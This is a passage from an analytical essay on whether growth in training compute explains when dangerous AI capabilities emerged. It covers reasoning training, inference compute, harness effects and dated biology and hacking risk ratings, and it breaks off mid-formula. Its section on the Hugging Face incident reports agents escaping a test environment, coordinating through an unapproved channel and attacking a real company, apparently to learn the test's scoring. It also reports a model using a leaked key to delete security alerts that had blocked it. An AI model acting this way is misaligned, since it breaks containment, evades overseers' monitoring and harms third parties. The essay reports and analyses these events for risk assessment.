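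Neither experiment added new facts about the world. The extra text seems to have helped the model learn more from the facts it already had, much as averaging several models does. The original text also had to stay in the mixture. Other researchers have found that models trained on generated text can get worse, and Kim and colleagues credit the mixture with preventing this.

Developers more often use a large model to write text for a smaller one to train on, which is called distillation. According to Epoch AI's essay, the small language model DistilBERT kept 97% of the abilities of the larger BERT with about 3% of its training compute. Studies usually count only the smaller model's compute, so the reduction looks like software progress even though it depended on a training run that used much more compute. If studies also counted the larger model's compute, they would attribute some of the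 progress now credited to better data to compute instead.

The same point applies to distillation. It lets developers reproduce an ability cheaply, but Ho notes that it doesn't advance the best models, because someone has to train the larger model first. Distillation mainly helps developers who are catching up, so it does little to explain when the first dangerous system appears.

To go beyond what people have written, a developer needs a way to tell good generated examples from bad ones. Reasoning training relies on checks a computer can do, such as running a program to see whether it works or verifying a mathematical proof. A computer can also check whether a hacking attempt succeeds against a test machine. But no calculation can confirm that a laboratory procedure for growing a virus works, and a model that has never read about a step can't reliably invent it. Compute can therefore probably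 replace much more human data in hacking than in virology.

Generated text also became useful for training too late to affect most of the history that the common account has to explain. A program must first learn from human writing before it can write useful text, and no system in 2012 wrote well enough to teach another one much about language. The September 2026 experiment did not include generated text, and nobody has published a comparable test at the scale of a frontier model, so it is still unclear how much human writing the newest systems could have done without.

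## Gains from reasoning training, tools and computing at the time of use

Until 2024, nearly all the computation behind a language model went into pre-training, so training compute was a fair guide to what the model could do. This became less true with reasoning training, which improved models a great deal while adding little to training compute. It also made it worthwhile to use far more computation on each answer.

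### How reasoning training works

OpenAI introduced the first reasoning model, o1, in September 2024. A reasoning model writes out its working, often thousands of tokens long, before it answers. According to Epoch AI's *Quantifying the algorithmic improvement from reasoning models*, developers train such a model by fine-tuning it on examples of written reasoning and then applying reinforcement learning.

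The reinforcement learning needs problems whose answers a computer can check, such as sums with known results. The model writes several attempts at each problem, and a checking program marks each one right or wrong. In one common method, a right attempt scores 1 and a wrong one 0, and the reward for each attempt is its score minus the group's average. If 4 attempts out of 16 are right, the average is 0.25, so each right attempt gets +0.75 and each wrong one −0.25. The training program then makes the tokens in the right attempts slightly more likely and those in the wrong ones slightly less likely. Over many rounds, habits that lead to right answers, such as checking a step or starting again, become more common, and the written working tends to get longer.

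If all 16 attempts fail, every reward is zero and the model learns nothing from the problem. The method therefore needs a model that can already solve some of the problems some of the time, which takes a good deal of pre-training. Learning is also slow because the model gets only one reward for a whole attempt, whereas pre-training corrects it at every token. The philosopher Toby Ord, in *How Well Does RL Scale?* (2025), estimates that a model gets less than a ten-thousandth as much information per operation from reinforcement learning as from pre-training.

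Reasoning training still gave very good results at first. Epoch AI fitted a curve relating the test scores of ordinary models to their pre-training compute, then used it to estimate how much compute GPT-4o, o1's likely predecessor, would have needed to match o1. On a test of PhD-level science questions, it would have needed about nine times as much. Across three tests and several pairs of models, the central estimate was that reasoning training improved scores as much as a tenfold increase in pre-training compute, with a range from no gain to a hundredfold, although it probably added less than 20% to training compute. About a tenth of the tests Epoch AI looked at showed essentially no improvement. Most tests consist of closed questions with checkable answers, so they probably make reasoning models look better than they are.

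### GPT-4.5 and GPT-5

Before GPT-5, OpenAI had used about 100 times more compute for each whole-numbered GPT than for the one before. To continue that trend, GPT-5 would have needed 10²⁷ FLOP of pre-training, according to *Where have the really big AI models gone?* in the AI newsletter Transformer. But Epoch AI's *Why GPT-5 used less training compute than GPT-4.5* (2025) concludes that GPT-5 very likely used less training compute than GPT-4.5, which OpenAI had released six months earlier. GPT-5 still did better than GPT-4.5 on many useful tasks, including programming.

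Epoch AI explains this with round figures. Suppose GPT-4.5 cost $200 million to pre-train and $2 million to post-train. If reasoning methods cut the pre-training needed for the same performance tenfold, a model could match it with $20 million of pre-training and the same $2 million of post-training. OpenAI could in principle have applied the new methods to a model of GPT-4.5's size, but Epoch AI thinks this would have taken more experiments, post-training data and time than OpenAI had, with rivals already ahead in programming.

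On the scale of ability that Ho and colleagues built from 38 tests, GPT-4.5 scores 2.09 and GPT-5 scores 2.65. By their average estimate of what compute adds, an unchanged method would need about 28 times as much training compute to gain that much. Even o1-mini, a small reasoning model from September 2024, scored higher than GPT-4.5, at 2.16. These comparisons leave out the extra computation that reasoning models use to answer, but they show that the largest training run does not necessarily produce the most capable model.

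OpenAI's overall use of compute did not fall. Epoch AI estimates that the company's spending on compute for research and development, including both experiments and final training runs, rose from about $5 billion in 2024 to about $9 billion in 2025. Both figures are based on projections reported in the press.

Epoch AI also predicted that GPT-6 would probably take more training compute than GPT-4.5. Companies could multiply post-training compute cheaply only while it was a small part of the total, which Epoch AI expected to last little more than another year. When OpenAI released GPT-6 Astra in September 2026, it said that the model came from its largest training run yet, on more than 100,000 chips (Axios, *"Welcome to the AGI era," OpenAI says as GPT-6 Astra debuts*, 2026). OpenAI's president, Greg Brockman, said that no earlier run had used so many (PC Gamer, *Jensen Huang says 100,000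 Nvidia GPUs were used*).

The forecast therefore seems to have been right, but the only evidence is OpenAI's own account, and the company hasn't said how many operations it used. That number can't be worked out from a count of chips alone, because it also depends on how long the run lasted, and chips do less useful work in reinforcement learning. In its cost estimates, Epoch AI assumes that chips reach 5% to 20% of their top speed in reinforcement learning, compared with 15% to 35% in pre-training.

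### The break of April 2024

If training compute determined the pace of progress, abilities should have improved fastest when training runs were growing fastest. In the Rosetta Stone paper, Ho and colleagues looked for a change of pace by fitting two straight lines to the scores of the best models. The lines fit best when the slope changed in April 2024. Ability rose by 0.352 units a year before then and by 0.689 afterwards.

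That is an acceleration of 1.95 times, just short of the researchers' detection threshold of 2. When they tested the method on simulated data with no acceleration, it still detected one in 38% of cases on average, with rates from 14% to 54% depending on the noise and the period covered. An acceleration found this way is therefore weak evidence by itself. It gains some support from METR's measurements of task length, whose doubling time may have shortened from seven months to four during 2024. But the two measures cover many of the same models, so they are not independent.

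Ho and colleagues think reasoning models are probably why a forecast made in September 2024 would have been too low for the following year. Every model that advanced the frontier after October 2024 was a reasoning model. The bend in the fitted lines comes about five months before o1, although a sudden jump late in the year could have pulled it earlier. Non-reasoning models were also improving quickly. The October 2024 version of Claude 3.5 Sonnet scored 0.30 units above Claude 3 Opus, released that March. Reasoning training may therefore explain most, but not all, of the acceleration.

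Faster growth in training compute is a much worse explanation. Most of the best models in the two and a half years after GPT-4 used less than three times its training compute, according to Epoch AI's article on GPT-5, even though the largest runs were growing fivefold a year. One of those models, OpenAI's o3, the successor to o1, scored 0.91 units above GPT-4. Based on the average effect of compute in the Rosetta Stone paper, tripling training compute adds about 0.18 units, or a fifth of that gain.

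Training compute estimates for closed models are rough. Epoch AI estimated 1.6 × 10²⁵ FLOP for Claude 3 Opus from its test scores, so that figure isn't independent evidence about the effect of compute. But the estimates would have to be badly wrong to reverse the conclusion that the best models improved faster in a period when their training compute was growing more slowly than that of the largest runs.

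### What longer answers cost

An answer 30 times as long needs roughly 30 times the compute, but the extra tokens raise scores. Ord found that 100 times as much inference compute typically takes a reasoning model from about 20% to about 80% on a demanding mathematics test. Each tenfold increase therefore adds around 30 percentage points, until the gains shrink near the top. The gain can be smaller on broader tests. Artificial Analysis' *GPT-6 Astra* reports scores of 43 at the model's lowest listed reasoning setting, 52 at the next and 57 at the highest.

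In an earlier essay, *Evidence that Recent AI Gains are Mostly from Inference-Scaling* (2025), Ord separated the effect of reasoning training from the effect of longer answers. He compared Claude 3.7 Sonnet, a reasoning model, with the October 2024 version of Claude 3.5 Sonnet, which he assumed was its starting point. He drew a line through the newer model's scores at different answer lengths, then measured how far below the line the older model's score fell. That gap is the gain from training alone, and the rest of the improvement comes from longer answers.

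| Test | Gain at equal length (percentage points) | Gain from longer answers (percentage points) | Share from longer answers |
|---|---|---|---|
| Competition maths (MATH level 5) | 6 | 28 | 82% |
| PhD-level science (GPQA Diamond) | 9 | 15 | 63% |
| Harder competition maths (Mock AIME) | 4 | 45 | 92% |

Epoch AI credited the gains about equally to training and to computing at the time of use. It treated the newer model with its thinking mode off as a measure of training alone, but even in that mode the model wrote at least twice as much as the older one. Ord's correction for this is sound, although it covers only one pair of models.

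As in the earlier example with 30 points, Ord's percentages depend on which gain he counts first. He counts the reasoning training first, at the old answer length, and then adds the extra tokens. If he had first given the old model 30 times as many tokens, without reasoning training, it might have gained very little, since he writes that the training made long answers productive.

Ord then estimated the gains from further reinforcement learning, using two charts OpenAI had published for o1 that plot scores against training compute and inference compute. The line for training was about half as steep, so raising a score from 20% to 80% would take 10,000 times as much reinforcement learning, compared with 100 times as much inference compute. He guesses that it would take a million times as much reinforcement learning to match the step from one GPT generation to the next, which took 100 times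 as much pre-training.

Scaling up reinforcement learning was affordable while it was a tiny part of training. If it costs 1% as much as pre-training, making it ten times larger adds 9% to the total training cost. Once the two cost the same, as xAI suggested they did for Grok 4, another tenfold increase multiplies the total by 5.5. In October 2025 Ord concluded that cheap gains of this kind were nearly over and that companies would have to rely on longer answers, which add to the cost of every use.

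Epoch AI's *How persistent is the inference cost burden?* (2026) accepts much of this but doubts the 10,000-fold figure. OpenAI had removed the numbers from the compute axes of its charts, and the slopes are estimated from a handful of points. A better training method can also change the slope. In one comparison at much smaller scale, a newer method improved more than twice as fast with compute as an older one. So Ord's estimate is a reasonable reading of o1 and o3, but a poor basis for predicting how much compute later methods would need.

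The cost of a given result also falls quickly. In April 2025, a small OpenAI model needed about 43 million tokens to solve 27% of a set of very hard mathematics problems. By December, GPT-5.2 needed about 5 million, at roughly a third of the cost. Epoch AI estimates very roughly that costs generally fall five- to tenfold a year. At the faster rate, a task that costs $50,000 when a model can first do it would cost $500 two years later. An ability can therefore exist for a year or two before most people can afford it, so a risk could also be dated from when the ability becomes widely affordable.

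### One model, two scores

ARC-AGI-3 is a test of small puzzle games without instructions. The player must discover the rules and the goal by playing, and the score depends on how few actions the player needs compared with people. A language model can play only through a harness, a program that shows it each position, carries out its moves and determines what it can remember.

ARC Prize's *OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra on ARC-AGI-3* gives results for the same model in two harnesses, with the cost of each run.

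| Reasoning effort | Standard harness | Provider Adapter harness |
|---|---|---|
| None | 35.2% ($49,791) | 96.7% ($23,457) |
| Low | 17.5% ($38,166) | 98.0% ($21,298) |
| Medium | 38.6% ($48,090) | 98.4% ($19,285) |
| High | 54.8% ($40,705) | 99.9% ($18,817) |
| Extra high | 59.3% ($37,317) | 98.4% ($18,147) |
| Maximum | 62.7% ($26,098) | 98.6% ($17,332) |

The difference is in how much Astra can remember. In the Standard harness, it carries forward only the notes it chooses to write. The Provider Adapter also keeps Astra's private reasoning from one request to the next, and condenses the record when it grows too long. OpenAI had found the same problem in July 2026 with an earlier model, GPT-5.6 Sol. According to OpenAI's *How enabling two settings tripled our scores on the ARC-AGI-3 benchmark* (2026), the official harness discarded the model's reasoning after every move and eventually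 dropped the oldest moves, so the model had to work out the game again and again. When OpenAI changed both settings, the model's score on the public games rose from 13.3% to 38.3%, and it wrote about a sixth as many tokens.

OpenAI has an interest in high scores, but ARC Prize's own runs with Astra support its results. On the games Astra solved in both harnesses, it used 49% fewer tokens with the adapter than in the Standard harness. TNW's *OpenAI’s AGI number came from a harness, not the model* points out that Astra scored 34 points higher with the adapter and no reasoning effort than in the Standard harness at maximum effort. It also warns against the widely repeated comparison of Astra's 99.9% with GPT-5.6 Sol's 7.8%, since Sol got that score in the Standard harness. Within that harness, the rise from Sol to Astra is from 7.8% to 62.7%.

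This large gain required no added compute, in training or in use. The adapter probably only removed a handicap, since OpenAI trains its models to work with their earlier reasoning in view. That would mean the model had the ability all along. But anyone who tested Astra only in the Standard harness would have badly underestimated it, and more reasoning effort would not have closed the gap. A test for a dangerous ability could underestimate a model in the same way.

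Even within the Standard harness, a higher cost doesn't reliably mean a higher score. Maximum effort scored much higher than medium effort and cost little more than half as much, probably because a model that has worked out how a game works wastes fewer moves.

Tools further weaken the link between computing power and capability. In another harness, Astra could write and run programs, and for a maze game with guards it built a route finder, a set of combat rules and a model of the patrols. A model with 49 billion active parameters, such as DeepSeek-V4-Pro, performs about 10¹¹ operations per token it writes. A route finder that examines a million positions at 100 operations each needs 10⁸ operations, a thousandth of what the model needs to write one token. A model can therefore save a great deal of computation by writing such a program when the task suits it.

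### Moved compute or a new method?

These gains can also be attributed to compute, used at a different stage. In *RL Environments and RL for Science*, the industry analysts Kourabi and Patel (2026) argue that the major gains in ability come from increasing the compute for reinforcement learning. Ord estimated that companies had already increased this compute about a millionfold by October 2025. Total spending also kept growing. Epoch AI reports that Anthropic's spending on compute and infrastructure has grown about fourfold a year, from $433 million in 2023 to nearly $10 billion in the third quarter of 2026 alone, although that includes the cost of serving customers.

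Epoch AI's *Keeping up with the GPTs* (2026) says that the companies with the most compute developed reasoning models first, and that greater efficiency probably can't make up for having a tenth of a rival's compute. But it also describes the gain from reasoning as much larger than the gain from most other innovations.

The other reading is that the money bought so much because someone had found a method that could use it. In its reply to Ord, Epoch AI notes that reinforcement learning lets models do tasks they could not do before with any amount of inference compute, which supports this reading. If that is right, extra inference compute was not enough by itself to produce the gains.

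The dates also support the second reading. DeepSeek-R1, a Chinese reasoning model, came out within months of o1 and nearly matched it on some tests. Epoch AI estimates that R1 took about 4 × 10²⁴ FLOP to train, and guesses that o1 took ten times as much. GPT-4, released in March 2023, a year and a half before o1, took about five times as much as R1. OpenAI therefore had enough compute for a training run of R1's size well before anyone released a reasoning model.

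The comparison is somewhat unfair, because R1 also benefited from nearly two years of other improvements, and DeepSeek trained its base model partly on the output of an earlier reasoning model. But if better software cut the compute needed threefold each year, GPT-4's fivefold advantage in compute would make up for about a year and a half of those improvements. Final training runs in 2023 were probably already big enough for the method to work, though more compute for experiments may have helped researchers find it.

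A direct test would take a model from before reasoning training, such as the original GPT-4, and let it use as much compute on each problem as a reasoning model does, by writing longer answers or by making many attempts and choosing among them. If it caught up, compute at the time of use would be enough to explain the gains. A second experiment would apply today's reasoning training to models pre-trained with as much compute as GPT-3 and GPT-4. If the training worked on the smaller model, that would suggest the method had been the bottleneck since 2020, whereas if it worked only on the larger one, that would show how much pre-training the method needs.

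Ord also proposes increasing reinforcement learning tenfold, keeping everything else the same, and measuring how the curve of score against answer length moves. Outsiders can't run this test on released models because each new model includes other improvements, but the companies could. They could also publish the number of operations spent on pre-training, reinforcement learning and experiments, and the number of tokens used in each test. OpenAI's claim of a record training run and Anthropic's claim that most of its 2026 models stayed below 10²⁶ FLOP suggest opposite conclusions about the role of compute. Without the unpublished figures, outsiders can't tell how much of either company's progress came from compute.

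## What changed when developers and testers first reported dangerous capabilities

The common account's last premise is that growth in compute determines when serious risk began. If so, dangerous abilities should appear first in the models trained with the most compute. Since early 2025, AI companies and government testers have published dated results that allow a partial check, but they have published almost no compute figures with them.

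OpenAI's ratings come from its Preparedness Framework, which sets the company's capability thresholds. Anthropic has a similar policy, in which AI Safety Level 3 (ASL-3) is the first level of stronger safeguards. The UK's AI Security Institute (AISI) is a government body that tests models from several companies.

| Date | Model | Result | Basis | Training compute |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| February 2025 | GPT-4.5 | "Medium" for biological and similar weapons, "Low" for hacking | test results | no figure, but OpenAI's largest model at the time |
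| May 2025 | Claude Opus 4 | Anthropic's first ASL-3 safeguards | precaution | not published |
| July 2025 | ChatGPT agent | OpenAI's first "High" for biology | precaution | not published |
| February 2026 | GPT-5.3-Codex | OpenAI's first "High" for hacking | precaution | not published |
| April 2026 | Claude Mythos Preview | completed AISI's 32-step simulated attack | test results | not published, and outsiders disagree |
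| September 2026 | GPT-6 Astra | OpenAI's first "Critical" for hacking | test results | no figure, but OpenAI's largest run by its own account |

### The largest model and the first "High" rating

GPT-4.5 and ChatGPT agent, released less than five months apart, offer the clearest test of whether computing power alone explains the risk. OpenAI's *GPT-4.5 System Card* (2025) describes GPT-4.5 as the company's largest language model, but "not a frontier model". OpenAI built it mainly by scaling up pre-training and did not make it a reasoning model. It could help experts plan how to reproduce a known biological threat, so OpenAI rated the risk "Medium", but considered it limited because such experts already know a great deal.

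ChatGPT agent can search the web, run programs and work through many steps. It was the first OpenAI product rated "High" for biological risk, as Fortune (2025) reported. "High" means that a model could meaningfully help a novice cause severe biological harm. OpenAI had no definitive evidence that ChatGPT agent could do this, but it chose the rating as a precaution because its earlier models had come close to the threshold and this one was slightly better.

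GPT-4.5 and ChatGPT agent both answered questions about the five stages of creating a biological threat. GPT-4.5, tested without its safeguards, scored 0% on one stage and 19% on another. ChatGPT agent and the reasoning model o3, both with web access, scored above 20% on all five. But on a multiple-choice test of virology troubleshooting, GPT-4.5 scored about as well as the reasoning models of the time, and ChatGPT agent did no better than its predecessors.

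Tools probably explain much of ChatGPT agent's advantage over o3. SecureBio, a biosecurity organisation, found that it performed at about o3's level except on tasks that require combining many sources. On ten such questions, it got four right, compared with an average of 1.5 for o3. The comparison is small, and it is somewhat unfair to o3 because SecureBio had picked questions that o3 usually got wrong. During two other tests, ChatGPT agent apparently changed and began to answer after a single step of about 15 seconds, without its usual searches. Its scores then fell below o3's. If the underlying model was the same, this drop happened without any change in training compute.

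The two ratings may not be comparable. OpenAI revised its framework in April 2025, between the two releases, and it rated GPT-4.5 "Medium" after taking safeguards into account. OpenAI has also not published ChatGPT agent's training compute, so outsiders cannot be certain that it was lower than GPT-4.5's.

Two other comparisons avoid most of these problems. In February 2025, under the same rules, GPT-4.5 did worse on most of OpenAI's tests for dangerous abilities than o1, o3-mini and deep research (a research tool built on a reasoning model). In August 2025, OpenAI treated the reasoning version of GPT-5 as "High" in biology, again as a precaution. This was a higher rating than GPT-4.5 had received, although Epoch AI thinks GPT-5 very likely took less training compute.

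GPT-4.5 did lead in one dangerous skill, persuasion. In a simulated con game, it persuaded GPT-4o to hand over money in 57% of conversations, more than any other model tested, often by asking for only two or three dollars. It also tricked GPT-4o into saying a secret word 72% of the time, compared with 24% for deep research. More pre-training may therefore have made GPT-4.5 more persuasive, although these tests measured its effect on another AI model, not on people. Later ratings could not show such a pattern because the April 2025 version of OpenAI's *Preparedness Framework* tracks biological and chemical weapons, hacking and AI self-improvement, but not persuasion.

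### What a precautionary date records

In May 2025, Anthropic released Claude Opus 4 under its AI Safety Level 3 (ASL-3) safeguards, which make it harder for users to get help with chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapons, and harder for outsiders to steal the model. Anthropic wrote that it had not yet determined whether Opus 4 needed these safeguards. It had concluded that its previous model, Claude Sonnet 3.7, did not.

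According to Anthropic's *Activating AI Safety Level 3 Protections* (2025), the company began preparing the safeguards because it expected models released soon afterwards to be more likely to reach the threshold. Using the safeguards early also let Anthropic improve them before they became essential. The activation date therefore depends partly on when the safeguards were ready and how much doubt Anthropic was willing to accept.

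The same is true of OpenAI's precautionary ratings. A company may adopt one because its model has improved, because it has run better tests, or because it has become more cautious. Even if every developer published its compute, these dates would give only a rough idea of how much compute a dangerous ability takes.

Anthropic has not published the training compute of Opus 4 or Sonnet 3.7, so outsiders cannot tell whether Opus 4, its first ASL-3 model, was also its largest.

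### Hacking from "Low" to "Critical"

Progress in hacking was much faster than in biology. GPT-4.5 solved 2% of a set of professional-level puzzles that require breaking into a system to find hidden text, given 12 attempts at each. In July 2025, ChatGPT agent was about as good as o3, and neither could complete a simulated attack on a small online shop, even with hints. By November 2025, the coding model GPT-5.1-Codex-Max could complete a scenario with the same name.

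OpenAI first gave a "High" rating for hacking to GPT-5.3-Codex, also a coding model. The rating means that, in OpenAI's terms, a model removes bottlenecks that keep attackers from operating on a larger scale. OpenAI's *GPT-5.3-Codex System Card* (2026) reports that the model completed 12 of 15 simulated attacks at least once in 16 tries, while its predecessor, GPT-5.2-Codex, completed 8. The newer model did no better on the professional puzzles and only slightly better at exploiting flaws in web applications (90% against 87%).

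OpenAI called this rating a precaution too, because doing well on all three tests was necessary for "High" but not sufficient. Irregular, a security company, tested GPT-5.3-Codex independently and found that it solved none of the challenges involving long, multi-stage attacks. In Irregular's three other categories, the general-purpose GPT-5.2 did as well or better, though it may have been tested in a different harness. Irregular's *Model Evaluation* calls the "High" rating "a conservative deployment posture".

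A change in training may explain part of the improvement. Pulse 2.0's *OpenAI Reveals GPT-5.3-Codex, A Faster ‘Agentic’ Coding Model Built For Long-Running Work* reports that GPT-5.3-Codex was the first model OpenAI had trained directly to identify software vulnerabilities. GPT-5.4 Thinking followed a month later and was the first general-purpose model with the same safeguards, according to OpenAI's *GPT-5.4 Thinking System Card* (2026). It makes sense that a model specialized for programming reached the threshold first. But OpenAI has published no compute figure for either model, so more compute could also explain the improvement.

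The evidence for Astra was much stronger. A model is "Critical" for hacking if, without human guidance, it can either find and exploit unknown flaws of every severity in many well-protected systems, or plan and carry out new kinds of attack on such systems when given only a general goal. In August 2026, OpenAI said it could not rule out that Astra had this level of ability. On 1 September, it said in *Path to Astra* (2026) that it believed Astra did.

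Astra scored 100% on a public test of turning known flaws into working attacks. Some of the answers might have been in its training data, so OpenAI built a second test from 20 recent flaws in V8, the part of Chrome that runs JavaScript. Astra far outperformed GPT-5.6 Sol, OpenAI's previous leading model, and used far fewer tokens. During the test, it also found and used two previously unknown flaws. In expert-led assessments, it broke out of a hardened browser and, separately, gained full control of a hardened operating system from an ordinary user account.

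OpenAI judged its own model, and outsiders can't check most of this evidence. But the "Critical" rating required stronger safeguards, and OpenAI delayed parts of Astra's development and release while it prepared them. OpenAI had little reason to invent a finding that would slow down its own product. Its *Safety overview* (2026) repeated the rating when Astra came out on 3 September.

Astra fits the computing-power explanation well, since OpenAI's largest training run also produced its most dangerous model. But this is only one case, and Astra also used different training methods from its predecessors, so outsiders can't tell how much of the improvement came from the larger run.

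### The 32-step attack

AISI's "The Last Ones" simulates a 32-step attack on a company's network, from initial reconnaissance to complete control, that AISI estimates would take a human expert 20 hours. In April 2026, AISI's *Our evaluation of Claude Mythos Preview’s cyber capabilities* reported that Anthropic's Mythos Preview was the first model to finish the whole attack. It did so in 3 of 10 attempts and completed 22 steps on average. The next best model, Claude Opus 4.6, averaged 16.

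Each attempt could use up to 100 million tokens, and the models were still making progress at that limit. Anthropic has not published Mythos Preview's size, but if the model performed about 10¹¹ operations per token, as DeepSeek-V4-Pro does, a full attempt would take up to 10¹⁹ FLOP, or about twenty times AlexNet's training compute. The figure would be lower if the token limit includes repeated readings of the same text, because developers can store and reuse much of that computation.

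A tester with a smaller computing budget might have missed the ability. McFadyen, Jorgensen and colleagues (2026), in *How Inference Compute Shapes Frontier LLM Evaluation*, studied up to 12 models on seven difficult tests. On five of them, they used budgets 10 to 1,000 times larger than usual, let the models submit answers repeatedly and had them summarise their work when it grew too long. Larger budgets raised scores substantially in several fields, including hacking. Newer models usually scored higher at large budgets, so a test with a small budget can miss much of the progress between generations.

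The same effect appears in AISI's estimates of how long a hacking task a model can complete. AISI allows only 2.5 million tokens per task to keep the results comparable over time. Under that limit, OpenAI's GPT-5.5 solved five of the six longest tasks on every attempt. Without the limit, it also solved the sixth every time. When someone first reports a dangerous ability therefore depends partly on how much computation the tester is willing to pay for.

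Inference compute was important, but it wasn't enough by itself. Opus 4.6 had the same 100 million tokens and never finished the attack. Something in Mythos Preview's training must also have helped, whether more compute, better methods or better data.

AISI later tested a newer version of Mythos Preview. AISI's *How fast is autonomous AI cyber capability advancing?* reports that this version finished "The Last Ones" in 6 of 10 attempts, while GPT-5.5 finished it in 3 of 10. With so few attempts, the difference could be due to chance. But the newer version also completed AISI's second simulated network, "Cooling Tower", in 3 of 10 attempts, which no model had done before. A model can therefore cross a threshold between releases, and a list of new models would not show when that happened.

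### Does the order follow training compute?

The comparison of GPT-4.5 and GPT-5 is good evidence against the claim that the model with more training compute is always the first to be dangerous. It isn't proof, because it relies on an outside estimate of compute and a precautionary rating. Astra is evidence for the claim.

ChatGPT agent was rated "High" in biology but below "High" in hacking, though its training compute was the same for both ratings. Hacking may need more compute than biology does, but then there is no single amount of compute at which AI becomes dangerous. The amount would also depend on what developers train a model to do.

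Comparing models from different companies is even harder. Claude Mythos used twice as much training compute as Grok 4 if the outside guess is right, but less than a fifth as much if it is among the 2026 models that Anthropic puts below 10²⁶ FLOP. No one can use the public record to rank Claude Mythos, Opus 4 or GPT-5.3-Codex by training compute until their developers publish figures.

### Ability in tests and risk in the world

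All these results come from tests or from a company's judgement about them, and a model that does well in a test may add little to real-world danger. The clearest evidence of this difference between test results and actual danger is in biology, because researchers have watched novices do the laboratory work.

In February 2026, Hong and colleagues published a randomised trial in which 153 novices attempted a series of laboratory tasks with or without help from AI models. In the group with AI, 5.2% completed the work, compared with 6.6% in the group without it, and the difference was not statistically significant. The high failure rate in both groups suggests that practical skill was the main obstacle, and that the models did not remove it.

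The trial can't rule out a sizeable benefit. With two groups of about equal size, the percentages correspond to four successes against five. The AI group would have needed about 13 successes, well over twice the other group's rate, for the difference to be statistically significant on a standard test. The participants also used models from mid-2025, which were much weaker than those of late 2026. The result is weak evidence about newer models or about people who already have laboratory training.

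OpenAI ran a simpler trial before it released ChatGPT agent. People with backgrounds in science or engineering, but not biology, answered written questions about producing two biological agents. On one, those with ChatGPT agent averaged 50.5% and those without it 44.7%. On the other, the averages were 36.9% and 37.8%. OpenAI had designed the trial to detect only a large effect and found none. The participants used a version with safeguards, so the result partly reflects how well the safeguards worked. The questions also didn't test the laboratory skills on which most people in the later trial failed.

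Seven experts who tried ChatGPT agent without its safeguards thought it could help people with some laboratory experience much more than it could help beginners. It could condense days of research into minutes, but it also made mistakes that might set a semi-experienced user back by months.

Hacking tests differ from real attacks mostly because real networks are defended. AISI's simulated networks had no defenders, and setting off an alarm had no consequences. AISI therefore concluded only that Mythos Preview could attack small, weakly defended networks once it had access to them. *Dynamic Cyber Ranges* (2026) reports that AI attackers succeeded 41% to 100% of the time in various simulated networks without defenders, but 0% to 55% of the time when AI agents defended the networks. In one military scenario, a defender based on Opus 4.6 kept the attackers out of all 15 computers.

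These were simulations too, and many real organisations have no such defenders. Still, the simulations show that the same attacking model can be very dangerous to one network and nearly harmless to another. Progress in AI can also strengthen both attackers and defenders, so greater attacking ability doesn't automatically mean greater risk.

### The Hugging Face incident

In July 2026, OpenAI was running AI agents on ExploitGym, a test in which models try to turn software flaws into working attacks. The agents left the test environment and broke into the systems of Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and datasets. METR's investigation, published that August, found that about 1,200 supposedly isolated agents had exchanged more than 70,000 messages and files through an unapproved channel. About 700 joined the attack. METR thought their main aim was probably to find out how the test's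 scoring worked.

The agents had to be able to find and exploit weaknesses in a real company's systems. ChatGPT agent, which got stuck in a simulated online shop a year earlier, would probably not have managed this. Earlier systems were safer in this respect because they were less capable.

The agents also needed tools. A language model that only writes text can't break into anything, but these agents could run programs and reach other computers. The testers had also told them to develop attacks.

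Weak containment let the attack reach a real company. Based on later tests, OpenAI believes that the safeguards on its public products would have prevented the incident, which implies that the agents were running without them. This is OpenAI's own favourable assessment of its safeguards. But it also paused some of its training for two weeks and strengthened isolation, network controls and monitoring, which suggests that it considered these too weak.

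A milder version of the problem had appeared in February. During one of OpenAI's simulated attacks, GPT-5.3-Codex triggered so many alarms that the system blocked it from finishing. The model then found a key that the testers had accidentally left in a log file, used it to delete the alerts and completed the task. After OpenAI fixed the flaw, the model kept trying similar methods without success.

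All three factors seem to have been necessary, so giving each a percentage of the blame would be as arbitrary as dividing the 30 points in the earlier example. Compute also contributed in at least one other way, because running so many agents at once takes a lot of it. OpenAI has not said how much training compute the models involved used.

A model's tendencies matter as well as its abilities. After the incident, OpenAI gave models the hardest ExploitGym tasks and added decoy security systems that they could attack instead of solving the task. Without its safeguards, GPT-5.6 Sol tried to get into the decoys in 56% of tests. Astra, which is better at hacking, never tried. OpenAI credits changes in training, including more consistent grading during reinforcement learning. The results show that a more capable model won't necessarily attempt more unauthorised attacks, but OpenAI ran the tests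 itself in a simulation, so Astra may not always behave this way.

OpenAI's *Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities* (2026) treats the incident and the evidence about Astra as separate developments. Astra took no part in the attack, and OpenAI had not rated any earlier model "Critical", its highest level of danger. A serious break-in therefore happened before any OpenAI model had officially reached that level.

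### "They all needed far more compute"

A defender of the compute account can reply that these details hide the main pattern. Regardless of their order, training each of the six models required far more compute than anyone used to train AI ten years earlier.

This is almost certainly true. GPT-4 took about 11,000 times as much compute as AlphaGo Lee, one of the largest training runs of early 2016, and even DeepSeek-R1 took about 2,000 times as much. Nothing suggests that any of the six used less than R1.

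Some evidence also suggests that recent methods would not have been enough with less compute. The gpt-oss-120b model fell short of "High" even after OpenAI fine-tuned it to be dangerous. Its chip-hours suggest that training took roughly 3 × 10²⁴ FLOP, more than 1,000 times AlphaGo Lee's compute. A developer with the methods of 2025 but only the compute of 2016 would very probably not have produced any of the results in the table.

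The reply is therefore a strong argument that growth in compute was necessary. It does not show that this growth determined the date, because the newer models also used the transformer architecture, were trained on trillions of tokens of text and, except for GPT-4.5, were trained to reason. A comparison across a decade can't separate the effects of these changes from the effect of compute.

OpenAI gave its first "High" rating to ChatGPT agent 28 months after releasing GPT-4 in March 2023. ChatGPT agent performed about as well as o3 on most tasks, and Epoch AI estimates that o3 took less than three times the training compute of GPT-4. If ChatGPT agent took about as much compute as o3, the usual fivefold annual growth would have produced that increase within about eight months.

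## How falling compute requirements spread dangerous capabilities, and what this means for legal thresholds

The best-funded developer is the first to build a model with a dangerous ability, and many other people can build or run such a model later. The test results of 2025 and 2026 mostly concern the first date. The later date may matter more for harm, because a company can monitor and ban its own users, but nobody can do that to people who run a model on their own computers.

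Growth in compute helps to explain the first date, but the second depends on the fall in the compute and money needed for a given ability.

### Why access widens while the leaders stay ahead

Pilz, Heim and Brown (2023), in *Increased Compute Efficiency and the Diffusion of AI Capabilities*, set out a simple model of this process. A developer's spending buys a number of operations, and those operations produce a certain performance:

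performance = *f*ₐ(*f*ₕ(spending))

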